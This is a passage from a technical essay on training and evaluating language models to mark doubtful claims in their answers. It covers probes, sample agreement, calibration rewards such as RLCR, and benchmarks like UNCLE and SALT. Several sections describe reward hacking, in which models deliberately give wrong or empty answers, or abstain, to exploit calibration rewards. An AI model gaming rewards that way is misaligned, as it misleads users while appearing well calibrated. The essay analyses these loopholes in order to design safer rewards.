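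| Method | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether it is right | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Agreement between sampled answers can do worse than guessing at detecting repeated errors, because those errors all get top confidence while some correct answers vary and score lower. The probes performed best, which suggests that the activations contain some evidence of doubt that doesn't appear in the text.

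SpanUQ's labels have the same weakness. By Zhang and colleagues' percentages, the people who checked the 2,000 spans found about 373 errors, of which about 147 had labels below 0.5. So for roughly four in ten errors, most of the samples that mentioned the claim supported it. Drawing more samples would not reveal those errors, and a probe that learned these labels perfectly would miss them too.

A second model can help, because different models often repeat different errors. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues had a second model process the first one's answers and added a probe on the second model's activations. This raised the probes' scores on repeated errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. A second model probably wouldn't help with the obituary, though, if both models had learned from copies of it.

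### Cost, access and transfer

| Source of confidence | Access needed | Extra work per answer | Use on new subjects and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the likeliest tokens | 3–8% more time with Fadeeva and colleagues' method | No training needed, but weak on long answers |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | Five to ten more answers, plus comparisons | No training needed, but weaker on science and geography than on biographies |
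| Probe | Activations | Less than 3% more time for SpanUQ | Worked on new medical questions, but usually needs training for each model |
| Stated confidence | Text only | One short reply | No training needed, but quality varies by model |

Probes are the best choice for a company that runs its own model. Obeso and colleagues' probes can mark text as the model generates it, and SpanUQ takes less than 50 milliseconds once the answer is complete. Most of the time and money goes into preparing the probe. The SpanUQ team spent about $1,000 on labelling and 40 hours of GPU time on sampling for a model, then three to nine hours on training the probe. Sampling for every answer is far slower than running a probe, but a developer can instead sample once and use the scores to train the model to mark its own uncertain spans.

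People outside the company usually can't see a commercial model's activations, but they can run its answer through an open model and apply a probe to the open model's activations. When Obeso and colleagues tested probes on text from other models, discrimination was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. They used five open models, the largest of which was Llama 3.3 70B. The method may therefore work less well on answers from today's best models, which have learned many facts that an open model hasn't.

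A probe's performance also depends on its training material. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. SpanUQ used the same kinds of prompts for training and testing, so its results are weak evidence of how it would perform on other kinds, such as legal questions.

### When the question is ambiguous

The samples might also differ on Wendling's university because two chemists had that name, one trained at Leipzig and the other at Berlin, even if the model has learned both facts. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) calls uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic and uncertainty from the question or the language aleatoric. Most confidence scores combine the two. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that a program that relies on these scores will predict errors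 on ambiguous questions even when the model has learned the answers. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) raises the same problem for vague medical questions.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking the user to clarify when a question is ambiguous, and hedging or searching when the model lacks knowledge. To detect ambiguity, a model lists the possible meanings of a question without answering it. For "When did the series The Office end?", the list might include the British and American versions. The method then merges entries that mean the same thing and measures how evenly the probability is spread over the remaining meanings. Two equally likely meanings give a score of 1 bit, while a 90/10 split gives 0.47.

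Nahum and colleagues leave the answers out because they can be misleading. A model with information about only one Wendling may give his university for both men, which hides the ambiguity. It may also guess differently when the same question is reworded, which makes a clear question look ambiguous. On three sets of questions, their method produced between a quarter and a twenty-sixth as much text as methods that also generate answers. Its average discrimination was 0.63, compared with 0.61 for those methods, so neither approach detects ambiguity reliably.

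For a single doubtful span, a developer could make the question more specific and sample again. If nearly all the new answers about "Karl Wendling, the chemist born in 1874" give Leipzig, the original question was probably ambiguous, and the answer should specify which Wendling it describes. If the new answers are still split between Leipzig and Berlin, the model probably lacks the information, and "Leipzig" should get a question mark. In this example, nine of the ten original samples give the same birth year, so they probably don't describe two different men.

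## Training a model to place the marks

Most of the methods in the previous section need extra samples, a probe or a second prompt for every answer. Training does that work in advance. The developer estimates confidence for a large set of sample answers, and the model learns from them to write marks as it goes. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. The model answers thousands of questions, such as "Tell me about Ellen Harcastle".
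2. A second model splits each answer into claims.
3. A program labels every claim, for example by searching for evidence. Suppose it finds support for four of the claims about Harcastle and a source that contradicts "She died in 1931".
4. The second model rewrites the answer, marking the doubtful claim and leaving the others plain.
5. The developer fine-tunes the first model on the rewritten answers.
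6. The developer refines the marks with preference training or reinforcement learning.

In preference training, the model gets two answers to the same question and learns to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For reinforcement learning, the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question, scores each one, and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

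The fourth step is easy to get wrong, because fine-tuning on "She died in 1931 (?)" teaches the model the wrong year along with the question mark. The developer could leave the year's tokens out of the training loss, or replace the claim with "I am not sure when she died", which avoids the false date but gives the reader no date to check.

### Truth or the model's own doubts

The third step depends on what counts as doubtful. A program can label a claim by whether it is true, or by the model's own uncertainty, usually measured as disagreement among sampled answers. The two labels differ for lucky guesses and repeated errors:

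| The claim | Label from truth | Label from the model's samples |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the samples agree | Plain | Plain |
| Right, but the samples disagree | Plain | Marked |
| Wrong, and the samples disagree | Marked | Marked |
| Wrong, but the samples agree | Marked | Plain |

Truth labels suit a question mark that means "less than a 75% chance of being right", because they record whether each claim is right. They can also teach a model to distrust errors it makes consistently, if those errors share a feature it can recognise. Truth labels leave lucky guesses unmarked, but this does little harm over many examples. If the model guesses a hundred death years and gets forty right, the labels mark sixty and leave forty unmarked, so the model can learn that such guesses are right about 40% of the time.

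The drawback of truth labels is that they are only as reliable as the evidence behind them. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that incomplete or disputed reference answers materially distort estimates of calibration. Such answers would also distort labels used for training.

Labels based on the model's own uncertainty need no outside evidence. The SpanUQ labels that Zhang and colleagues collected are of this kind, and a developer could use them to decide where to put marks in training answers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) converts confidence values into hedges with a fixed table, then fine-tunes the model on the hedged text without changing what it asserts. At a confidence of 0.4, the botanist's date would become "She died in 1931. It is somewhat doubtful." After this training, the model's hedges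 reflect its uncertainty, but an error it makes consistently will still appear without a hedge. I therefore expect truth labels to be the better choice wherever someone can check the claims.

### Doubt suppressed and doubt misplaced

*LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two failures that training has to fix. Models state things as fact when they don't know them. When they do express doubt, they often hedge about facts they could have given correctly. LoGU has one training stage for each failure.

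Two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, answered questions about people, 38 chosen topics, and things users had mentioned to chatbots. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked each one against Wikipedia or Google results. It then rewrote false claims as admissions of uncertainty, so that a wrong date of birth became "I am not sure when [a person] was born". LoGU's mark is therefore closer to an editor's gap than to an underdot, since the reader learns what is missing but usually doesn't see the model's best guess.

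To keep the text readable, the team aimed to express doubt in one of every five claims. If more than a fifth of an answer's claims were false, a program picked some of the false ones at random for rewriting and dropped the rest.

The first stage fine-tuned the model on about 38,000 of these improved answers. For the second stage, the team made a bad version of each answer that expressed doubt about true claims and asserted false ones. Preference training on about 24,000 pairs then taught the model to prefer the improved answer to the original, and the original to the bad one. Each stage took less than two hours on eight GPUs.

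These are the results for Mistral's biographies:

| | Before training | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims per answer | 17.7 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| Incorrect claims per answer | 27.9 | 11.4 | 6.5 |
| Expressions of doubt per answer | – | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Accuracy of the plain claims | 39% | 55% | 65% |
| Doubts that were justified | – | 77% | 81% |

A mark counts as justified if the model gets the marked fact wrong when asked for it directly. By that measure, most of the marks are justified, and the unmarked claims are much more reliable.

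But the number of errors fell by 21 per biography, while the model added only about six expressions of doubt, so it must have dropped most of those errors without marking them, along with nearly a third of the correct claims. The training data probably taught the model to do this. An average Mistral biography has about 18 correct claims, so the one-in-five rule allows only four or five expressions of doubt, and the program would have dropped more than twenty false claims. Yang and colleagues say that LoGU preserves the total information content, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

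The models' doubts were justified less often on other subjects. On the set with 38 topics, only 55% of Mistral's doubts and 48% of Llama's were justified after both stages. When Mistral was prompted to express uncertainty but not trained, the figure was 30%.

Using preference training alone, without fine-tuning, made biographies slightly more accurate (69%) but doubts less accurate (77%). When Yang and colleagues trained Llama on answers written by Mistral, accuracy on biographies after the first stage was 47% instead of 59%, and justified doubts after both stages were 68% instead of 71%. Models have different gaps in knowledge, so a developer should collect the answers from the model being trained.

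### Rewarding honest confidence

LoGU's marks are all or nothing. To train a model to state a numerical confidence, a developer needs a reward that it can't increase by exaggerating. The Brier score has this property. Suppose an answer has a true probability p of being right and the model states confidence q. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on q. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so an honest q gives the lowest penalty. For the botanist's date, where p is 0.4, that penalty is the 0.24 from the first section.

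The other term, p(1 − p), is zero when p is 0 or 1, so a model that can choose its answers can avoid the penalty by saying something certainly true or certainly false. If it replies "banana" to a question about the year of Harcastle's death and states a confidence of 0, its Brier score is perfect, while an honest attempt at the year receives a penalty of 0.24.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fix this by adding a point for a correct answer. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

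reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. With honest confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which simplifies to p². That always increases with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

| Answer | Expected reward, Brier score only | Expected reward, RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| "Banana", confidence 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "1931", confidence 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.16 |
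| "Edinburgh", confidence 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 |
| A certain answer, confidence 1 | 0 | 1 |

The balance between the two terms matters. If the Brier penalty counted double, "1931" would have an expected reward of −0.08, and "banana" would again score higher. Log loss, another standard penalty, causes the same problem. It grows without limit as the confidence given to a wrong answer approaches 100%, and with one point for correctness, nonsense scores higher than any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

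Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and report that models do it on practical datasets by deliberately giving wrong answers or abstaining on some questions. They also connect the safe rewards to the exams that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Averaging the scores from these exams over many thresholds t gives a reward that a model can't hack. If each threshold has weight 2(1 − t), the average is exactly the RLCR reward.

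Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence. The table shows accuracy and the average gap between confidence and accuracy on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA gap | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, gap |
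|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR made the model far better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the benefit came from the reward, since prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its own uncertainty only reduced its calibration gap on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's discrimination was less impressive, at 0.69, so its confidence matches its success rate much better than it picks out individual errors.

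By November 2026, reinforcement learning that targets confidence was the leading approach to more reliable answers, according to *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But RLCR gives one score to one short answer, and its guarantee doesn't apply to long ones. In a biography, the model chooses what to claim, so it could fill the answer with safe, empty statements. "Ellen Harcastle was a person" is certain to be true and would get the full point, while "She died in 1931" would get 0.16. Rewarding correctness makes this worse, so the reward also needs a term for relevance or coverage.

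### A score after every sentence

In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to write a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long answer. They took the training questions from about 80% of WildHallu, a set of 7,919 people, places and things that chatbot users had mentioned.

One study briefly fine-tuned a model to teach it the format, then compared three kinds of further training. The first was more fine-tuning, on answers with scores from a fact-checker. The second was preference training on pairs of answers with identical sentences, one with the fact-checker's scores and the other with random wrong ones. The third was reinforcement learning, in which a frozen copy of the model checked the facts.

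The reward for a sentence with confidence c and factual score f, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, is based on

f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c).

The published code rescales this, stretches the differences and adds a small bonus for correctness. It gives these rewards:

| Stated score | Sentence entirely true | Sentence entirely false |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.1 | −31.6 |
| 9 | 32.4 | 17.2 |
| 5 | 28.5 | 27.0 |
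| 0 | −30.1 | 31.6 |

A false sentence with a score of 10 brings a very large penalty, while a false sentence with a score of 9 still earns a fair reward. Choosing 10 over 9 therefore raises the expected reward only if the sentence has more than about a 98.5% chance of being true.

The bonus is too small to close the loophole that Damani and colleagues describe. A deliberately false sentence with a score of 0 earns 31.6, while an honest 50–50 guess with a score of 5 earns only about 27.7 on average. The model doesn't seem to have exploited this. Its answers were about as long and as factual as before, and the researchers found no systematic repetition or copying in 100 outputs from each trained version. A penalty for drifting from the original model and other small rewards, such as one for informative answers, may have helped.

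Here are the Brier scores for Llama when it scored its own answers. LUQ, the main comparison, estimates confidence from agreement among samples.

| Method | WildHallu | Biographies | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ | 0.145 | 0.200 | 0.167 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.089 | 0.166 | 0.194 |
| Preference training | 0.063 | 0.092 | 0.103 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.060 | 0.101 | 0.101 |

The trained model was also 20 times faster than LUQ. But LUQ was not trained to match its scores to the truth, and much of the difference is in calibration. On PopQA, LUQ ranked sentences almost as well as the trained versions did. The correlation between confidence and truth was 0.625 for LUQ and 0.630 for the version trained with reinforcement learning.

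Fine-tuning may do worse because it treats the scores as unrelated words. After one true sentence, the fine-tuned model's most likely score was 10, and its second most likely was 0. For the model trained with reinforcement learning, the most likely scores were 10, 9, 8 and 7, in that order. This is only one example, but it fits the results.

LoVeC's main limitation for marking is that it gives each sentence one score, even if only one claim in the sentence is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues chose to score sentences because sentences are easier to read than separate claims and don't require an extra step to extract the claims.

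### Confidence first, then facts

CURE, the method in *Think Through Uncertainty*, has the model reason about its uncertainty, then list its claims with a confidence score for each. A final prompt turns the list into prose that omits claims scoring below a chosen threshold and shows the scores of the rest.

Its training has three stages:

1. The model learns the format from examples in which a larger model has corrected the confidence scores to match a fact-checker's verdicts. Reinforcement learning then rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the reasoning.
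2. Preference training compares two versions of the same claims, one with the original confidence scores and one with corrected scores. Since the claims don't change, the model learns only about confidence.
3. Reinforcement learning gives each claim 1 point if it is true and 0 if it is false, minus a charge of 0.6. This stage doesn't apply the reward to the confidence scores, so as to leave them undisturbed.

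The researchers separated the last two stages because training for both aims at once, by adding a Brier term to the reward for true claims, had failed. As the model's accuracy improved, high confidence nearly always raised the reward, and about 95% of its confidence scores ended up above 0.9. GRPO also compares whole answers, which differ much more in their claims than in the accuracy of their confidence scores, so a good confidence score had little influence on the reward.

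Another weakness of the joint reward was that its Brier term gave every claim up to 1 extra point. If 0.6 was still deducted per claim, a false claim with a confidence of 0 would add 0.4 to the reward. A constant bonus has no effect when each question gets one answer, but in a list it rewards the model for every claim it adds. The model apparently didn't pad its answers with false claims, since 84% of its claims were still correct.

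On Llama 3.1 8B, CURE did better than L2RF, which uses reinforcement learning to improve factual accuracy but doesn't train confidence:

| | FactBench | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims, L2RF | 77.1% | 79.4% | 47.1% |
| Correct claims, CURE | 84.4% | 90.2% | 65.9% |
| Discrimination, untrained model | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Discrimination, CURE | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Accuracy rose on all three, but discrimination on biographies fell slightly, and the average calibration gap there rose from 0.12 to 0.19. The researchers say the untrained model gave uniformly low confidence to answers that were mostly wrong. That could explain its better calibration, but not its better discrimination, which depends only on the order of the scores. CURE also raised the share of correct claims on FactBench from 53% to 80% for Qwen3-4B.

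A developer who wants visible marks should change the third stage. With a charge of 0.6, a claim earns a positive reward on average only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. The botanist's date has a 40% chance, so its expected reward is −0.2, and the model learns to leave out the claim that most needs a question mark. The researchers chose 0.6 because it best balanced accuracy and coverage in a system that drops doubtful claims. A system that prints those claims with a mark could use a lower charge.

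### Rewarding a model for judging itself

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train a model to report its own uncertainty by writing a confidence score for each sentence. The main reward depends on how closely each score matches that sentence's agreement with other sampled answers. The model also earns smaller rewards for accuracy, calibration against the truth and correct formatting.

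The new element is a prediction. After each answer, the model estimates what share of its confidence scores match the samples. If F is the actual share and G is the model's estimate, the quality of its self-judgement is

Z = 1 − (G − F)².

Suppose three of four sentence scores match, so F is 0.75. An estimate of 0.7 gives a Z of nearly 1, and an estimate of 0.25 gives 0.75. Training multiplies an answer's advantage by 1 + Z only if the answer scores above the group's average on the main reward. An advantage of 0.2 would become about 0.4 with the higher estimate and 0.35 with the lower one.

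The team trained Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 on 2,000 questions from PopQA. Half were the questions on which, by the model's own assessment, it expressed its uncertainty best, and half were those on which it did worst. A second model can then turn the scores into suitable hedges without further training. The table shows how faithfully the scores followed the model's own uncertainty across ten question sets, where 1 is perfect.

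| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 0.83 |

With special prompting, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, though both now have stronger successors. Qwen's gain is large, but its cause is less clear. Z stays close to 1 unless the estimate is badly off, so the method roughly doubles the main reward's advantage for nearly all of the better answers. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from good self-judgement and how much from the extra weight on the main reward.

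The choice of label also affects the results. With metacognitive feedback, Llama's scores reflected its underlying confidence more faithfully than with ordinary reinforcement learning, but that confidence matched the truth less well, with a Brier score of 0.26 instead of 0.20.

### How training goes wrong

A trained model can produce marks that look sensible on a few examples and still be nearly useless. The botanist's biography might go wrong in several ways:

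| Failure | What the model might write | How a developer could spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Marks everything | A question mark after all five claims | Most marked claims are right |
| Marks only trivia | She died in 1931. I am not sure of her middle name. | The doubts look accurate, but plain claims contain as many errors as before |
| Drops hard claims silently | No mention of her death | Answers contain fewer correct claims |
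| Copies the style of doubt | She died in 1931, but it is not known when she died. | The doubts contradict the text or concern facts the model can give |
| Loses calibration on new subjects | Good marks on botanists, poor ones on chemicals | Confidence and accuracy drift apart on the new subject |

Training data can encourage a model to mark too much. In LoGU, people found answers most helpful when the target was to express doubt about one claim in five, and clearly less helpful and less fluent when it was three in five. The reward can also affect how much a model marks. Tan and colleagues designed a range of safe rewards, some penalising slight overconfidence more than slight underconfidence and others the reverse. In their experiments, models tended to lean towards the error that the reward penalised less. A developer could therefore choose a reward to correct a model that marks too much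 or too little.

None of these studies reports a model that marked only trivia, but some measures would reward a model for doing so. LoGU's share of justified doubts rises whenever the model expresses doubt about something it would surely get wrong, even if no reader would ask about it. Doubts can also be too vague. Models that Yang and colleagues had prompted but not trained often wrote things like "I have no detailed information about Annabel's early life", which doesn't warn the reader about any particular fact. After training, the doubts were more often about specific details, especially dates.

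In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) train a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then to write an answer that leaves out or softens whatever came from the unreliable steps. For Qwen3-14B, a score that combines accuracy with the number of supported claims rose from 67 to 73, while a version trained to abstain from answering scored 44. But the labels stay in the reasoning, so the final answer doesn't show what the model left out.

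Training examples can teach a model to imitate doubt. One of LoGU's training answers credits Leibniz with developing calculus, then adds "I am not sure whether he also invented the Leibniz calculus". Another calls Suthida of Thailand the queen consort but later disclaims knowledge of her royal title. A program that rewrites claims one at a time and then joins them won't detect such contradictions, so a developer should check the finished answers as well as the claims.

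Phrases like "it is not known" create a subtler error, because they suggest that nobody knows. The original model named the wrong parents when asked about Aegon the Conqueror, a character in George R. R. Martin's novels. After training, it wrote "The identity of his parents remains uncertain." A reader would probably conclude that the novels leave the question open, when only the model was unsure. Either "I'm not sure who his parents were" or a question mark with a printed definition would avoid this.

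Calibration is hardest to preserve on new subjects. The RLCR model was much worse calibrated on the other six sets than on HotpotQA, though still better than the untrained model. In a separate experiment on mathematics, fine-tuning on 500 examples before reinforcement learning improved calibration on other subjects, but accuracy on those subjects fell from 51% to 44%. LoVeC's scores held up better on new questions, but the questions in all three of its sets call for descriptions of people, places or things, so the subjects changed only modestly.

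A developer can detect some overconfidence without knowing the right answers. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the average confidence for each distinct answer. If only one answer can be right, the total shouldn't exceed 1. A model that gives 1931 a confidence of 0.7 in some samples and 1932 a confidence of 0.6 in others must be overconfident about at least one. The RLCR model's totals stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded it on unfamiliar questions.

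### Edited texts as training data

Editions encoded in EpiDoc might be useful for training a model to mark doubt in its own answers, because experts have already tagged doubtful text in them by hand. This is only a proposal, since all the methods above learn from answers that models wrote.

Edited texts could plausibly teach a model the form of the marks. They show marks that cover part of a word, distinguish a doubtful reading from a gap, and put rival readings side by side. LoGU's examples show none of this. A model that had seen thousands of edited texts might learn to close its tags and to mark "1931" instead of the whole sentence.

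The dots in printed papyrus texts can't teach a model when to doubt its own memory. An editor dots the M in "Marius" because the ink could also be a D, but the printed text doesn't show that reason. A model trained on the text alone could learn only where dots tend to appear, such as near the edges of gaps, and might put them in similar places in its own answers. LoGU got worse results when one model learned from another's answers, and an editor's doubts about a papyrus have even less to do with what a model has learned about botanists.

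The case is much stronger for transcription. If a developer pairs each edition with photographs of its pages, the model's input includes the damage that made the editor hesitate. The model could then learn to connect blurred ink with an `unclear` tag, as Guan and colleagues' model learned to tag text in artificially damaged images. Volunteer projects that keep earlier versions of their pages, such as Transcribe Bentham, could add truth labels.

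The developer would have to clean the data first, because editors use dots inconsistently, as Youtie complained, and projects apply the same tag to different kinds of doubt. A model that learns to reproduce restorations, the words inside square brackets, as ordinary text would also learn conjectures as facts. It would be safer to hide those words during training and keep only the size of the gap.

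A developer could test the proposal fairly cheaply by training three models. The first would train on edited texts and then on LoGU-style answers, and the second on the answers alone. The third would train like the first, but with the doubt tags in the edited texts moved to random words. If the first model placed its marks no better than the third, the editors' judgement about where to put the tags would have added nothing beyond exposure to the format.

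## Evaluating the marks

Comparing those three models would take some measure of how good their marks are, and no single number is enough. A model might mark the right claims but store badly inflated confidences, or it might have few errors to mark because it left out everything difficult. A full evaluation has to answer four questions:

| Question | Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Are the marks in the right place? | Precision | False claims marked / all claims marked |
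| | Recall | False claims marked / all false claims |
| | Overlap | False claims marked / claims that are marked, false or both |
| Does confidence separate true claims from false ones? | Discrimination | Chance that a random true claim has higher confidence than a random false one, with ties counting half |
| Do the stated degrees hold? | Calibration error | Gap between confidence and the share correct, averaged over groups of claims with similar confidence |
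| | Brier score | Average of (confidence − outcome)² |
| Is the answer still complete and specific? | Coverage | Correct claims given / facts the answer should contain |

Statisticians measure discrimination by the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The curve plots recall against the share of true claims that the model marks, as the threshold for marking rises from 0 to 1.

### Twenty claims, five of them false

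Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, 5 of them false, and the model marks 6 claims, 4 of them false. The marks have a precision of 4/6, or 0.67, and a recall of 4/5, or 0.80. Seven claims are marked or false, and 4 are both, so the overlap is 4/7, or 0.57. Of the 14 unmarked claims, 13 are true, so the unmarked text is 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the whole answer.

The table compares these marks with the alternatives. The penalties are the same as in the botanist's biography, 4 for an unmarked error and 1 for any marked claim, on the assumption that the reader checks every marked claim.

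| Policy | Precision | Recall | Accuracy of plain claims | True claims given | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark nothing | – | 0 | 75% | 15 | 20 |
| Mark the six claims | 0.67 | 0.80 | 93% | 15 | 10 |
| Mark everything | 0.25 | 1 | – | 15 | 20 |
| Delete the six claims | – | – | 93% | 13 | 4, plus six omissions |
| Decline to answer | – | – | – | 0 | Twenty omissions |

Marking every claim gives perfect recall but imposes the same total penalty on the reader as marking none. Marking six claims at random would also give an average penalty of 20, because a quarter of the claims are false and the expected penalty for leaving a claim unmarked (4 × 0.25) equals the penalty for a mark. The reduction therefore comes entirely from marking the right claims. Declining to answer would be better than marking only if the penalty to the reader for each omission were less than 0.5.

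The remaining text is equally accurate whether the six claims are deleted or marked. An evaluator who measured only its accuracy would rate a model that dropped hard claims, as LoGU's did, as highly as one that marked them. Coverage distinguishes the two, but only if the evaluator decides beforehand what the answer should contain. If the question called for 25 facts, the marked answer supplies 15 (60%) and the shortened one 13 (52%). Vague claims should also get less credit than specific ones, for example in proportion to Goren and colleagues' information score.

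One answer with only six marks is too little evidence to estimate precision well, since a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.90.

### The degrees behind the marks

Precision and recall ignore the stored confidences. Here are three sets of confidences for the same 20 claims:

| Confidence in the 14 plain claims | Confidence in the 6 marked claims | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
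|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.115 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.188 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.230 |

Pairing each true claim with each false one gives 75 pairs. In the first and third rows, the true claim has the higher confidence in 52 pairs, the false claim has the higher confidence in 2, and the two are equal in 21. Counting ties as half gives 62.5/75, or 0.83. The calibration error in the first row is 0.7 × |0.929 − 0.9| + 0.3 × |0.333 − 0.4|, or 0.04.

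The second row is another blanket disclaimer. The third ranks the claims as well as the first does, but with a threshold of 0.75 the program would print no marks. A developer could fix this by measuring how often claims at each level are right and replacing 0.95 with 0.33.

If the mark has a printed definition, evaluators can test that definition directly. Here, "less than a 75% chance of being right" holds on average, since 33% of the marked claims are right, compared with 93% of the unmarked ones. A stricter test would check claims with confidences just above and just below the threshold.

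Pooling claims from many answers can make discrimination look better than it is. Suppose a model makes 20 true claims about Einstein, each with confidence 0.95. In another answer, it makes 10 true and 10 false claims about Ellen Harcastle, each with confidence 0.6. Pooled discrimination is 0.83, because the Einstein claims outrank all the false ones. Within the Harcastle answer it is 0.5, so the marks there would be no better than random. An evaluator should report both figures, but the usefulness of marks inside an answer depends on the second.

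### UNCLE and its fixed lists of facts

In *UNCLE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) deal with coverage by telling the model which facts to include. A long question about *The Godfather*, for example, asks for the director, producer, cast, release date, running time, language and awards. Each fact also has its own short question, with a reference answer from the Wikidata database. The benchmark has about 4,000 long questions and more than 20,000 short ones, on people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases.

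The researchers first asked the model each short question five times. If all five answers were wrong, they classed the fact as unknown to the model, and otherwise as known. They then asked the model both kinds of question and told it to express uncertainty about anything it was unsure of. GPT-4o classified each fact in the answers as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among ten models.

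| Measure | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct facts / all facts stated as certain | 49–77% | 48–87% |
| Unknown facts / all facts given as uncertain | 8–58% | 3–42% |
| Unknown facts given as uncertain / all unknown facts | 0.8–6% | 0.5–5% |
| Known facts stated correctly / all known facts | 79–96% | 86–97% |
| Facts handled properly / all facts | 41–75% | 43–85% |

The results are worst in the third row, where no model expressed doubt about more than 6% of the facts it didn't know, even with an explicit instruction. The last row looks better because it combines the third and fourth rows, and the models knew most of the facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled 72% of facts properly in long answers but expressed doubt about only 1% of those it didn't know.

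When open models did express doubt in long answers, it was justified more often (37–58%) than with the commercial models (8–32%).

A model can do very well on the third row by doubting nearly everything. After seeing ten examples that paired a confident answer with a suitably uncertain one, Llama 3 8B expressed doubt about 92% of the unknown facts in short questions. But it stated only 14% of the known facts correctly, down from 89%.

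The rule for unknown facts is also too strict to judge question marks fairly. If a model has a 40% chance of getting the botanist's death year right each time, the chance that five answers are all wrong is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. So UNCLE would usually class the year as known and count the question mark in "1931 (?)" as unjustified. This probably explains some of the low figures in the second row, but not those in the third.

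All ten models date from 2023 and 2024. The UNCLE scores are a poor guide to what today's models would do, because some current models are much more willing to hold back from answering short questions, as Gemini 4 Argon's 4% rate on Artificial Analysis' benchmark shows.

### SALT and its exact answers

UNCLE still relies on a model to grade the answers. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoids this with SALT, a benchmark whose questions each have one exact long answer. A program generates most of the problems and works out the answers. The main results cover six tasks, including multiplying matrices, predicting the output of Python code, drawing logical conclusions and listing all the animals in a passage in order. The simplest task is to rewrite a string of DNA letters, swapping A with T and C with G. There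 are 1,748 problems in total, with 54,797 separate units, such as a number in a matrix or a letter of DNA.

The researchers tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both of which now have stronger successors. They measured confidence mostly from token probabilities, but also asked models to state how confident they were. Token probabilities had significantly better discrimination and calibration than stated confidence.

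In SALT, discrimination within single answers was only between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models. Pooled discrimination was clearly better for whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, than for single units, so a model's confidence may show which row contains a mistake without showing which number is wrong. More accurate models were not noticeably better at ranking their own units. This suggests that marks may not improve automatically as models do, although SALT didn't test probes or agreement among samples, which often do better than token probabilities.

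Reasoning made models more accurate but worse at distinguishing their correct units from their incorrect ones. The size of the decline in discrimination is unclear, because Amit and colleagues report a relative drop of 23% in their main results but a median of about 5% for models trained to reason in an appendix.

One way to repair calibration is to sort scores into bins and replace each score with the share of correct units in its bin. Of the methods tested, this reduced calibration error the most, but it harmed discrimination because units in the same bin end up with the same confidence. A developer who uses this method should keep the original scores for ranking.

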